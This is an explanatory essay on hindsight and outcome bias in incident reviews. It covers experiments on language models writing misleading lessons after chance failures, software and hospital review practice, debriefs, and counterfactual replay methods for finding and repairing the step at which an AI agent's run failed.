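Hindsight bias leads to rules that require foresight the agent didn't have. A reviewer who believes the danger was visible might write "ask before deleting a folder that holds the only copy of important records". The rule is reasonable, but the agent had no way to tell that this was such a folder. If it meets another one that looks just as harmless, it will delete that one too. This is one reason some organisations discourage the phrase "should have" in incident reviews. The bias can also make a review end too early. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a way of underestimating how much one has to learn, and a reviewer who thinks the loss was obvious may see no reason to look for missing information.

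Outcome bias leads to rules against sound decisions. Suppose an agent can export a report with a tool that works 84% of the time or one that works 60% of the time. It picks the first, which fails. A reviewer who treats the failure as proof of a bad choice may write the rule "use the other tool", which would raise the chance of failure on the next run from 16% to 40%. The agent could have foreseen the risk of failure, but its choice was still right because the other tool was more likely to fail.

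The same bias makes bad decisions look better when they turn out well. Walmsley and Gilbey found that pilots rated other pilots' decisions more harshly after a crash than after an uneventful flight, although the information before take-off was the same. According to The Psychologist, the researchers worry that a pilot who unwisely flies in bad weather and gets lucky will come to see the decision as wise. An article that Annabaa (2019) reposted gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam had broken off on many earlier flights before a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle. Reviews that begin only after harm will miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

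### Lessons from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes influence the lessons language models write for themselves. In each of 256 invented worlds, an agent performs a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and can use either of two tools. A log covers each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same, and someone has to redo a failed run by hand.

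Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and set the result to either success or a temporary error, such as an unavailable server. A model then wrote a lesson from this run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a memory system by Ouyang and colleagues. ReasoningBank has one prompt for successful runs and another for failed ones.

Next, a fresh session of the same model was given the log, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. The note was the lesson the model had written for that result, the lesson it had written for the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting them.

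The main result is that readers given the lesson from a good decision that failed by chance chose the worse tool in 11.6% of their next runs. The rate was 0.4% with either an irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. All the readers could see in the log that the other tool was better. In one sample log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs, so one more failure would lower its success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

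Nakayashiki's headline estimate, +0.112, measures how much the lesson added to the effect of the news of the failure. With the lesson written from the previous run, readers chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after a failure and 0.1% after a success, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With the irrelevant note, the gap was 0.3 points. The difference between the gaps is 11.2 points, or 0.112 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.126). This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the failure depends on which note the reader has. The same lesson had little effect without a reported failure. Readers who saw it after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

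Only some of the 11.2 points are clear mistakes. In half the worlds, the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so there was no good reason to switch, and the interaction was +0.042. In the other half, the record had no such statement, and the interaction was +0.181. A reader in those worlds could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken, but the lesson gave no new evidence of that, since the model wrote it from facts the reader already had. Nakayashiki treats the comparison between the halves as descriptive because they contain different worlds.

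The printed examples suggest that a lesson can go wrong when its reader applies it outside its intended scope. After its scripted run failed with the better backup tool, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to try the other tool immediately, in the same run, if the first one fails. That is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but the reader applied it to the first choice in a new run and picked the worse tool, even while noting that failures were independent. Grok 4.7 went further in one lesson and called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool.

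Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a three-sentence request that the writer judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew before the outcome, and recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures, with an invitation to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows the share of readers who chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

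| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with decision-quality note | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
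| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The models varied widely around the average. Three never switched to the worse tool, while Qwen did in almost two in five worlds. Each model read only its own lessons, so it's unclear from these figures whether a model wrote worse lessons or followed them less carefully.

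Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name wouldn't have caught the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures and never chose it afterwards, while Grok named it in none of its own and chose it in 10.5% of cases. A test with planted instructions would also have missed the problem, because Kimi K3 always ignored the bare order to use the worse tool but still followed its own misleading lessons.

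Both changes helped on average, but neither helped every model. The decision-quality note eliminated the problem for Gemini and had no detectable effect on Mistral. The single instruction produced the lower average, but it changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the common wording or the permission to change nothing made the difference. A writer that has learned to discount failures might also discount the first sign that a tool has really broken. Nakayashiki didn't measure this risk, and every failure in the experiment was a temporary error.

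Good luck had almost no effect. After a lucky success with the worse tool, readers given the lesson chose that tool in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for readers given the irrelevant note. One possible reason is the wording of the prompts. ReasoningBank's prompt for failures includes instructions to "think why the trajectory failed" and to prefer recovery procedures, which imply that something needs fixing. The scripts also differed, because the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. So the experiment doesn't show that models avoid the pilots' error of learning from a lucky flight.

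Nakayashiki's setting is much simpler than a deployed agent's work. The readers never ran a tool, and each saw one lesson once, while real playbooks accumulate many. The readers also had an accurate log to check the lesson against. An agent without such a log might rely on the lesson more, though Nakayashiki didn't test this. Nakayashiki also didn't include a control note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the results can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reading about the failure twice.

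### Can a model set the outcome aside?

Older models showed hindsight effects far larger than people's. Almeida and colleagues gave Kneer and Skoczeń's story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. For the first three, the harmful ending changed every judgement, with effect sizes (d) between 1.43 and 5.97. Part of the gap arises because d is divided by the variation in answers, and the models' answers varied less than people's. When GPT-4 was given both endings, its judgements of probability and negligence no longer differed between them, but its judgements of blame and punishment still did.

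Results from 2026 are less alarming on simple questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probability of everyday events, with or without first revealing an outcome. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't move their estimates towards it, and gave slightly lower ones than they did without it. Leaving out that instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points, less than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

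Clinical cases are closer to an agent's work, because the evidence arrives over time. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases. The model either requested evidence step by step or saw the whole case except the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. The evidence from three requests led to a correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for three facts picked from the whole case.

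Some requests returned nothing new, but that explains only part of the gap. When Ling compared equal numbers of facts, the retrospective choice still led to a correct diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. In 64.6% of cases, six requests failed to obtain the fact that the model later ranked first. An agent that reads its own finished run has the same advantage. It may correctly name the one check that would have revealed the problem but be unable to find the equivalent check in the next case.

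Telling a model to forget what it knows is unreliable when the knowledge comes from training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information from before 2023 when forecasting events that had already happened. They compared these forecasts with ones about events the models couldn't have known about. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy. Some of the remaining gap could exist because the second group's questions were harder. But on one set of questions, a model that had probably seen the answers in training did much better than one that hadn't, although the two were about equally good on events new to both.

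The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the leak. Models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps than the others, yet 98.8% of their explanations didn't mention later events. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a model has set the outcome aside just because its explanation never mentions it.

Jhang's results and these may both be right, since ignoring a sentence in the prompt differs from ignoring something absorbed in training. But models can also fail to ignore facts in the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Asking the models to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when the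 description left these out. The missing facts couldn't influence a fresh copy of the model that received only the redacted description.

### Judging the rule without the outcome

An incident review can use the same method by cutting the trajectory at the agent's decision. Someone removes everything after that point and gives the rest to a person or a fresh model session that hasn't heard about the incident. Mixing in similar runs that ended well helps, since a request to review a single run already suggests that something went wrong. The reviewer says what the agent should do next, then reads the proposed rule and judges whether someone who saw only the record up to the decision would have endorsed it.

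In the disk-space incident, that reviewer sees an agent about to permanently delete a folder based on its name and age. The reviewer could well endorse "ask before deleting data unless you have confirmed that another copy exists", because the record shows that the agent had not checked for one. After a chance failure of the better export tool, the same test would reject "use the other tool", because the log up to that point supports the agent's choice.

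A rule that fails this test can still be worth adopting if the outcome revealed something new, such as a false entry in the backup catalogue. A reviewer who saw only the earlier record would trust the entry and see no need to ask. The case for asking would then depend on how common such errors are, which the company would need to find out by checking more of the catalogue.

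## What does incident review practice do with "should have"?

A reviewer who hides the outcome still asks what the agent should have done. Many professional incident reviewers think nobody should ask this. If they are right, most of the agents described so far are learning from the wrong question, because they are prompted to say what should have been done.

In software companies, an incident review is usually an hour-long meeting a few days after an outage. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the group goes through what happened until someone asks what they are doing to make sure it never happens again. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered the resulting list of fixes the core purpose of the review.

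### The case against counterfactuals

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to explaining failures by what people should have done in *They Should Have …*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. Such statements are easy to make once the outcome is clear, and they feel like explanations, but Dekker calls this an illusion. "They should have checked" describes something that didn't happen, so an investigator who pursues it learns little about what did happen.

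The software engineer Lorin Hochstein applies the objection to outages in *The problem with counterfactuals* (2019). Suppose a bug reaches customers and the review concludes that an engineer should have written a test. The engineer may have believed that an existing test covered the feature, may not have known the feature existed, or may have been rushing to fix another outage. The review's conclusion fits all three cases, although each probably needs a different remedy. In Hochstein's other example, a team overlooks email alerts that would have led it to the problem sooner. If 90% of such alerts require no action, the team has learned to ignore them and is unlikely to keep following a rule to pay closer attention to email.

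Hochstein wants reviewers to ask instead how the action made sense to the person at the time. For the disk-space agent, the answer would include the instruction to free space, the folder's name and age, and the lack of a list of folders that hold only copies. The agent will meet these conditions again, so they are a better starting point for a rule than the fact that it didn't ask.

Microsoft's *Common traps to avoid*, a training page for engineers, lists phrases that reviewers should watch for, including "could have", "should have", "failed to" and "didn't". It also warns against judgemental adverbs such as "carelessly", and even against praising someone for acting "appropriately". Microsoft's reason is essentially outcome bias, since such language judges a decision by an outcome that the people making it couldn't know.

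That list covers more than counterfactuals. "The engineer didn't check the configuration" states a fact about the past, and reviewers who banned such sentences would struggle to record omissions. The problem arises when readers take the sentence to mean that checking would have prevented the outage and that the engineer had good reason to check. These are separate claims, one causal and one normative, and a reviewer can test both.

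### Choosing a remedy

The company can know why the deletion made sense and still not know what to change. It could keep a list of data that exists in only one copy, rewrite the agent's instructions or make deletions reversible. Preferring one of these means claiming that it would have made the loss less likely, which is a counterfactual. Hospital investigators make the same kind of claim when they call something a root cause. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents at a Scottish teaching hospital, cites a definition of a root cause as the element whose correction would prevent similar incidents.

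Microsoft's own example of a good investigation also depends on a counterfactual. Investigators had blamed pilot error for a series of accidents involving B-17 bombers. The military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that thousands of C-47 transport planes flying in the same part of the world had no such accidents. He interviewed pilots, looked at the B-17 cockpit, and found that the switches for the landing gear and the wing flaps were about three inches apart and worked identically. A pilot who meant to retract the flaps after landing could easily retract the wheels instead. Chapanis glued a small rubber wheel to one switch and a hard, angular flap to the other, and according to Microsoft, the accidents stopped.

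Chapanis went beyond "the pilots should have looked", but his remedy still assumed that they would have chosen correctly if the switches had felt different. Good evidence supported that assumption, much of it from outside the accidents. Comparison with the C-47s suggested that something about the B-17 was to blame, and results from the modified B-17s showed that the change worked.

Dekker and Hochstein's objection is therefore strongest against counterfactuals that come too early and end the inquiry. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a guide from a US government patient-safety website, describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. A nurse had sent the patient without a consent form, and a reviewer could have stopped there. The investigation found 17 errors. For example, the scheduling system identified patients by name instead of record number,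 and a junior neurosurgeon who suspected a mistake didn't speak up because the procedure had reached a delicate point. A reviewer who blamed the nurse might have relied on a true counterfactual but would have left the other 16 errors in place. Even a hospital that knows about all 17 still has to decide which corrections would prevent the next mix-up.

The lawn-mower experiments by Morris and colleagues give some support to delaying the question, because the "if only" that people wrote first influenced the remedy they chose. There is little direct evidence from real reviews. Hochstein and Microsoft both argue from experience and examples, without comparing reviews that allow counterfactuals with reviews that ban them.

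ACM Queue's article describes a company that put understanding first. Its author observed 12 engineers there for three months. Reviews focused on what each team had believed about the system and what pressures it was under, and teams could decide not to carry out a fix. In one incident, a security engineer had disabled some options in a shared piece of networking software, and another team's update then caused an outage. The review revealed that the security team had no record of which versions were in use across the company. The security team began tracking them and asking teams with old versions what kept them from upgrading. A reviewer who focused on what the security engineer should have done might have missed the lack of records. The observations show how engineers used their reviews, but they aren't evidence that outages became rarer.

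### Imagining the next incident

In *What could we have done differently?* (2021), Hochstein suggests that people who want to prevent a repeat would do better to ask what they should do if they see similar symptoms in a future incident. The phrase "similar symptoms" allows for a different cause next time. The system will also have changed. An earlier fix may have made the old failure impossible, or engineers may have new tools. Hochstein wouldn't usually ask even this question, preferring to spend the whole review on understanding what happened.

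The question has almost the same form as a rule, but it limits the rule to situations that an agent can recognise at the time, without hindsight. It also makes the reviewer consider harmless cases with the same symptoms, such as a large, old folder that nobody needs.

Hochstein doesn't test whether the forward-looking question produces better rules. In Hammell and Chan's balancing experiment, at least, thinking about the next attempt worked no better than thinking about the last one.

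Imagining future cases is one way to make up for having very few real ones. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations can learn when their most important events are rare. They can study each event in more detail, from several points of view, and they can add events that nearly happened, or might have happened, to the few that did. On this view a counterfactual is a legitimate source of experience, though less reliable than a real event.

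Near misses are the most concrete of these additions. If an agent proposes to delete the only copy of some records and the administrator notices in time, the company gets a warning without losing anything. But one manager may see an agent that almost destroyed the records, while another sees an approval step that worked. The company can't tell which of them is right from this event alone, because it would need to know how often the administrator catches such mistakes.

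March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. They warn that the methods organisations use don't guarantee agreement, correctness or better performance. A review team can agree on a rule in its final report without any evidence that the rule will work.

### Whether hospital reviews prevent repeats

Some of the most extensive research on what reviews achieve comes from hospitals. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to do a root cause analysis after an event that seriously harms a patient. A team reads the records, interviews the people involved, reconstructs the event and looks for the conditions that contributed to it. It then recommends changes to make a similar event less likely.

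*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 root cause analyses from one large American teaching hospital from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed solutions. They contained 499 solutions in total, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 731. Training made up 20.0% of the solutions, process changes 19.6%, and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8%, and changes to computer systems 4.6%.

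Some of the recommendations do little more than repeat the rule that had failed. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, the review team wrote that the hospital's "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", partly blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. In another case, after a patient received a lung scan meant for someone on the same ward with the same surname, staff were reminded how to identify patients correctly. In both cases the counterfactual is probably true, since following the policy would have prevented the event. But the policy was already in force, so restating it gives little reason to expect a different result.

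Objects left inside patients accounted for 25 of the 302 events, and they kept occurring throughout the eight years even though a team had analysed each one. Medication errors and surgery on the wrong part of the body also recurred. Kellogg and colleagues propose that repeats happen because of the type and quality of the solutions, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it. The hospital had roughly three retained objects a year in about 35,000 operations, a very small number from which to detect a rise or fall. The study also didn't compare the hospital with a similar one that didn't carry out these reviews, so the events might have been more frequent without them.

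*How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that root cause analysis is useful for finding causes but not for implementing effective preventive measures. Only two of the studies could show, even to some extent, that the analyses had made patients safer, which is a poor record after decades of use. However, many of the other 19 examined something other than safety improvements, such as the content of recommendations or the opinions of staff. Ten of the 21 described the recommendations as the method's main weakness.

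The scoping review *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023) found the same gap. None of its 11 studies gave comprehensive figures on whether incidents recurred. One reported similar incidents after repeated investigations, but it was the study by Kellogg and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence. In another, local managers rated the results of 277 completed actions as "much better" in 47.4% of cases, "better" in 37.0%, and "worse" in none. The managers had an interest in the changes having worked, and their opinions are weak evidence about harm to patients.

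Results from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs are more favourable. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found ten studies of these hospitals, all reporting improvements after the hospitals acted on the recommendations. PSNet also mentions a 2013 study in which the department's facilities that carried out fewer than four analyses had higher rates of adverse events than those that carried out more.

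These findings concern results after real changes, but all ten of Shah and colleagues' studies were retrospective and measured improvement in different ways. A hospital is also most likely to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably look better whatever it did. In the 2013 comparison, the facilities that investigated more may also have been better run in other respects. The department has a well-developed central system for these reviews, so they may work better there than elsewhere. The evidence doesn't rule out a real benefit, but it gives no reliable estimate of its size.

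*Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, a systematic review, argues that repeats of similar events are a better measure of learning than the total number of reports, which can rise just because staff get better at recognising problems. But recurrence is hard to measure, because someone must decide which events are similar. In one retained-sponge case at Kellogg and colleagues' hospital, the surgical count was wrong, but the X-ray that followed didn't cover the whole abdomen and the radiologist missed the sponge. A later case in which a nurse miscounts and nobody orders an X-ray is a repeat if the category is "sponge left in patient", but not if it is "surgeon and radiologist didn't agree on what to image". A rule to prevent that disagreement about imaging could work perfectly while the hospital's sponge figures stayed the same.

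The phrase "root cause" is also a problem. Peerally et al. (2016) argue that it implies one cause or only a few, and that techniques such as repeatedly asking "why?" encourage a simple chain of events when several conditions interacted. One response is to analyse events in groups. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) describes hospitals that look for patterns across many falls or medication errors instead of investigating each one alone. This resembles Chapanis's comparison of two kinds of aircraft, and it can help reviewers notice which features of an event are accidental.

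### Ranking remedies by strength

Kellogg and colleagues regard training and policy reminders as weak, based on a ranking from safety engineering often called the action hierarchy. In its simplest form, the best remedy is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a guard against it, and lastly a warning. Training and new policies rank near the bottom because they work only while people remember and follow them. The table applies the ranking to the B-17 and the disk-space agent. All the examples except Chapanis's switches are hypothetical.

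| Type of remedy | B-17 switches | Disk-space agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Give the two switches different shapes | Keep every deleted folder recoverable for a year |
| Guard against it | Lock the gear switch while the wheels are on the ground | Block a deletion until a program finds a second copy |
| Warn | Tell pilots to look before they reach | Add "ask before deleting" to the instructions |

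In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation introduced "Root Cause Analysis and Action", a revised form of root cause analysis that puts more emphasis on strong remedies. Behrhorst and colleagues give the example of test results that clinicians fail to pass on. Updating the policy on communicating results would be a weak action, while adding an automatic flag to the electronic patient record would be a strong one.

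This example doesn't fit the simpler ranking very well, because a flag on a patient record is a warning, and warnings are at the bottom. Hochstein's email alerts were automatic too, but a team that gets too many stops reading them. The strength of a software change depends on whether it still works when the person using it is busy or has forgotten the incident.

The case for the hierarchy is largely expert opinion, supported by experience in engineering. Kellogg and colleagues write that many authors "have asserted" that education and policy changes are weaker, but their own study doesn't compare how often events recurred after strong and weak remedies. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) graded recommendations from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and found most of them weak. The grades depend on the type of remedy, so they don't show that most of the recommendations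 failed.

The hierarchy ranks remedies by how reliably they take effect, not by whether they have the right scope. A reliable remedy with the wrong scope can do more damage than a reminder that people ignore. For example, a program that blocks every deletion is a strong guard, but it would also stop the routine clean-up the company wants its agent to do.

### Debriefs

The evidence is better for debriefs, also called after-action or after-event reviews, in which people discuss something they have just done. Armies use them routinely after exercises. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combines results from 46 groups of participants and reports an average effect of d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. It equates this to an improvement of 20% to 25%, from sessions averaging about 18 minutes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness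 of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) reports an effect of 0.79 across 61 studies.

Unlike most of the hospital research, these analyses rest largely on measured performance, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also included ratings by observers and by the participants themselves. The effect was much larger in studies with subjective measures (1.07) than in studies with objective ones (0.58). Only six of the 46 samples came from real work rather than simulations, though the effect in real settings was similar. Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. Better performance in the next exercise also doesn't show that a rare accident will recur less often, which these studies weren't designed to measure.

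Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a debrief also limits what the result can support. Participants had to work out lessons for themselves by discussing specific events, drawing on more than one source of information, and the discussion had to be meant to help them improve, not to punish them. Being told by a coach how to improve didn't count. The finding is therefore about people who took part in both the event and the discussion. A written rule usually goes to someone who took part in neither, such as a new employee or an agent starting a new run, so successful debriefs are only indirect evidence that such a rule will help.

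Most reviews start with a failure, so they rarely examine the same behaviour when it goes well. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether this matters with 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite unit of the Israeli army. Each soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone without using a map, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible. After each exercise, a commander spent about 14 minutes reviewing it with him. Commanders in one company asked only about problems, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to success and what the soldier should keep doing.

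Over three exercises of increasing difficulty, the average score rose from 54 to 71 in the company that reviewed only failures and from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both failures and successes. The difference in improvement had borderline statistical significance (p of about 0.05). Ellis and Davidi couldn't assign soldiers individually, so each method had only one company, and other differences between the companies could have contributed. The company that improved more had also started lower and had more room to improve. The army didn't allow a group with no reviews or a group that reviewed only successes, so the study can't show how much either kind of review achieves alone.

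Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest how reviewing successes might help. At first, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes for a failure and about four for a success. After one company spent a week reviewing both failures and successes, its soldiers named more than seven causes for a success, while soldiers in the other company still named about four. Naming more causes gives a soldier more to compare, though it doesn't make an explanation correct. Ellis and Davidi point out that people who examine a success may discover that it was an accident.

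Reviewing successes also shows what a proposed rule would disrupt. If the company read the runs in which its agent deleted old folders without harm, it could count how many times an "ask first" rule would have unnecessarily interrupted the administrator.

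## Can we find out what would have prevented an agent's failure?

Developers can sometimes test what would have prevented an AI agent's failure. If they saved enough information during the run, they can restore it to the moment before a suspected mistake, change one action and let the agent carry on. This is called an executed counterfactual. Hospital investigators can't rerun an operation this way to see whether another identity check would have brought in the right patient. Without an executed counterfactual, a claim about what would have prevented the failure depends on somebody's reading of the trajectory.

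### Reading the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can find the mistake in a failed run by reading its log. Their dataset, Who&When, covers 184 failures of multi-agent systems. For each failure, the model has to name the agent and the step responsible. That step is the earliest one at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

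That definition is counterfactual, but nobody made the replacements. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and judging which correction would have worked. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 29 of the cases and classed 14 of the labels as uncertain. In seven of those, it found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several approaches and made a different mistake in each, so it made little sense to blame a single step.

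Accuracy has since improved. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find the responsible step from a language model's internal activity as the model processes the log. The network agreed with the label in 45.4% of cases in one part of Who&When and 33.3% in the other, compared with 32.0% and 19.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna going through the logs one step at a time.

On a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, the trained network scored 91.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6%. The dataset was made by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs, so the location of each error is known. But Jin and colleagues trained their network on other runs from the same dataset, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes itself. An agent that writes lessons from its own failures usually has to work from an ordinary log, so it may base those lessons on the wrong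 step.

### Running the counterfactual

To run a counterfactual, developers restore the agent's messages and environment as they were just before a chosen step. They replace the action at that step, let the agent continue to the end and record whether it succeeds. They repeat this many times because a language model's output is partly random. Then they do the same with the original action and compare the two success rates.

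The comparison is needed because a rerun can turn out differently by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures of three multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran each task from the start. Only 68.0% of the reruns reproduced the failure. When they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the system continue from there, the figure rose to 80.8%.

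Most of the reruns that ended differently still failed. Starting again from scratch, even with criticism of the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, while a single change at a suspicious step fixed 20.15%.

Ma and colleagues' DoVer system uses a language model to guess from the log where a run went wrong. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and resumes the run three times. This made 18% to 28% of failed attempts succeed on web and general-assistant tasks, and 49% on mathematics problems.

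The reruns also exposed wrong guesses. In one case, the model guessed that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had in fact opened that file in the original run, so when it followed a new instruction to open it, the attempt failed again. On the harder tasks, about 60% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't carry out the change. One agent needed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. The remedy was to give it that tool, since rewriting its instructions wouldn't have helped.

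*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries up to three replacements for each step and marks the step as responsible for the failure if any of them leads to success. The system produced validated repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. For programming tasks, it validated repairs by running the corrected program against tests, but for web-search and medical questions it relied on a language model's prediction of whether the changed run would have succeeded. The model that proposed the repairs was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the result on one of the search benchmarks by 21 percentage points.

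In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent decide again at each step, without suggesting a better action. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the last step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference. The method found the right step in artificial decision chains with known causes, but Shah didn't test its accuracy on real failures.

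### Measuring a repair

*Repairs for Whom?* gives a measure that credits a repair only for the success it adds. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, call it net gain:

R_e(r) = p_e(h, a′) − p_e(h, a)

Here r is the repair, h is everything that happened before the chosen step, a is the original action and a′ is its replacement. The executor, e, is the agent that carries out the rest of the run. Each p is the probability that the run then succeeds.

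Suppose a shopping agent has bought the wrong lamp. Developers restore the run at its fourth step and continue it 20 times with the original action and 20 times with a replacement. The agent buys the right lamp 6 times with the original action and 14 times with the replacement, so the net gain is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A replacement at the first step succeeds more often, 16 times out of 20, but its net gain is only 0.05 because the original action there succeeds 15 times. The agent was already likely to succeed from the first step and had been unlucky.

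Testing a repair without also rerunning the original action can't show that the repair prevented the failure, because the original action might have succeeded on another try. DoVer counts a guess about a failure's cause as validated if at least two of three repaired runs succeed. An original action that works 75% of the time would pass that test 84% of the time.

### The best repair depends on the agent

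Developers often test a repair with a different model from the one they deployed, such as a stronger one. Liao and Liang measured how much worse this works than testing with the deployed model. They collected failures of small open models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store that scores each purchase from 0 to 1. For each failure, they chose a fixed set of possible repairs at up to three steps. Language models proposed some repairs, a program with access to hidden facts supplied others, and some were random.

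Several models then continued the run from every possible repair, and Liao and Liang picked the best repair according to each model's results. They scored each pick by its net gain for the deployed model, using runs that had not been used to make the pick. The loss is the difference between this score and that of the repair picked from the deployed model's own runs. The table gives the losses when the deployed agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

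| How the repair was chosen | Loss in ALFWorld (success probability) | Loss in WebShop (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| One run of the 7B agent with its randomness switched off | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Runs of the 7B agent's own retrained successors | 0.55–0.60 | Not tested |
| At random | 0.71 | 0.16 |

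In ALFWorld, the repairs chosen from the 7B agent's own runs raised its chance of success by 0.82, while those chosen from the larger model's runs raised it by 0.57. The loss in WebShop was small in absolute terms, but there was less to gain there, and the larger model's choices gave up 45% of the benefit of choosing carefully, compared with 36% in ALFWorld. In a third test, with simulated customer-service conversations, the benefit of choosing carefully was only 0.10, and using a substitute model lost 0.03 of that. By the standard Liao and Liang had set beforehand, a benefit of 0.10 was too small for a proper test.

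One reason for the losses is that a strong model may not need the repair. In one failed ALFWorld run, the 7B agent's best repair was to go to the fridge at the first step. The 14B model usually succeeded from that step anyway, so this repair did not help it, and its best repair was to go to the fridge at step 20. A still stronger model, Qwen3.8-flash, succeeded after every possible repair and also without one, so its runs gave no information about what the 7B agent needed.

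This accounts for only part of the loss. In 41 of the 60 ALFWorld failures, the 14B model also succeeded less than half the time without a repair at the step where the 7B agent most needed one. Even in those 41 failures, the 14B model's choices lost 0.17.

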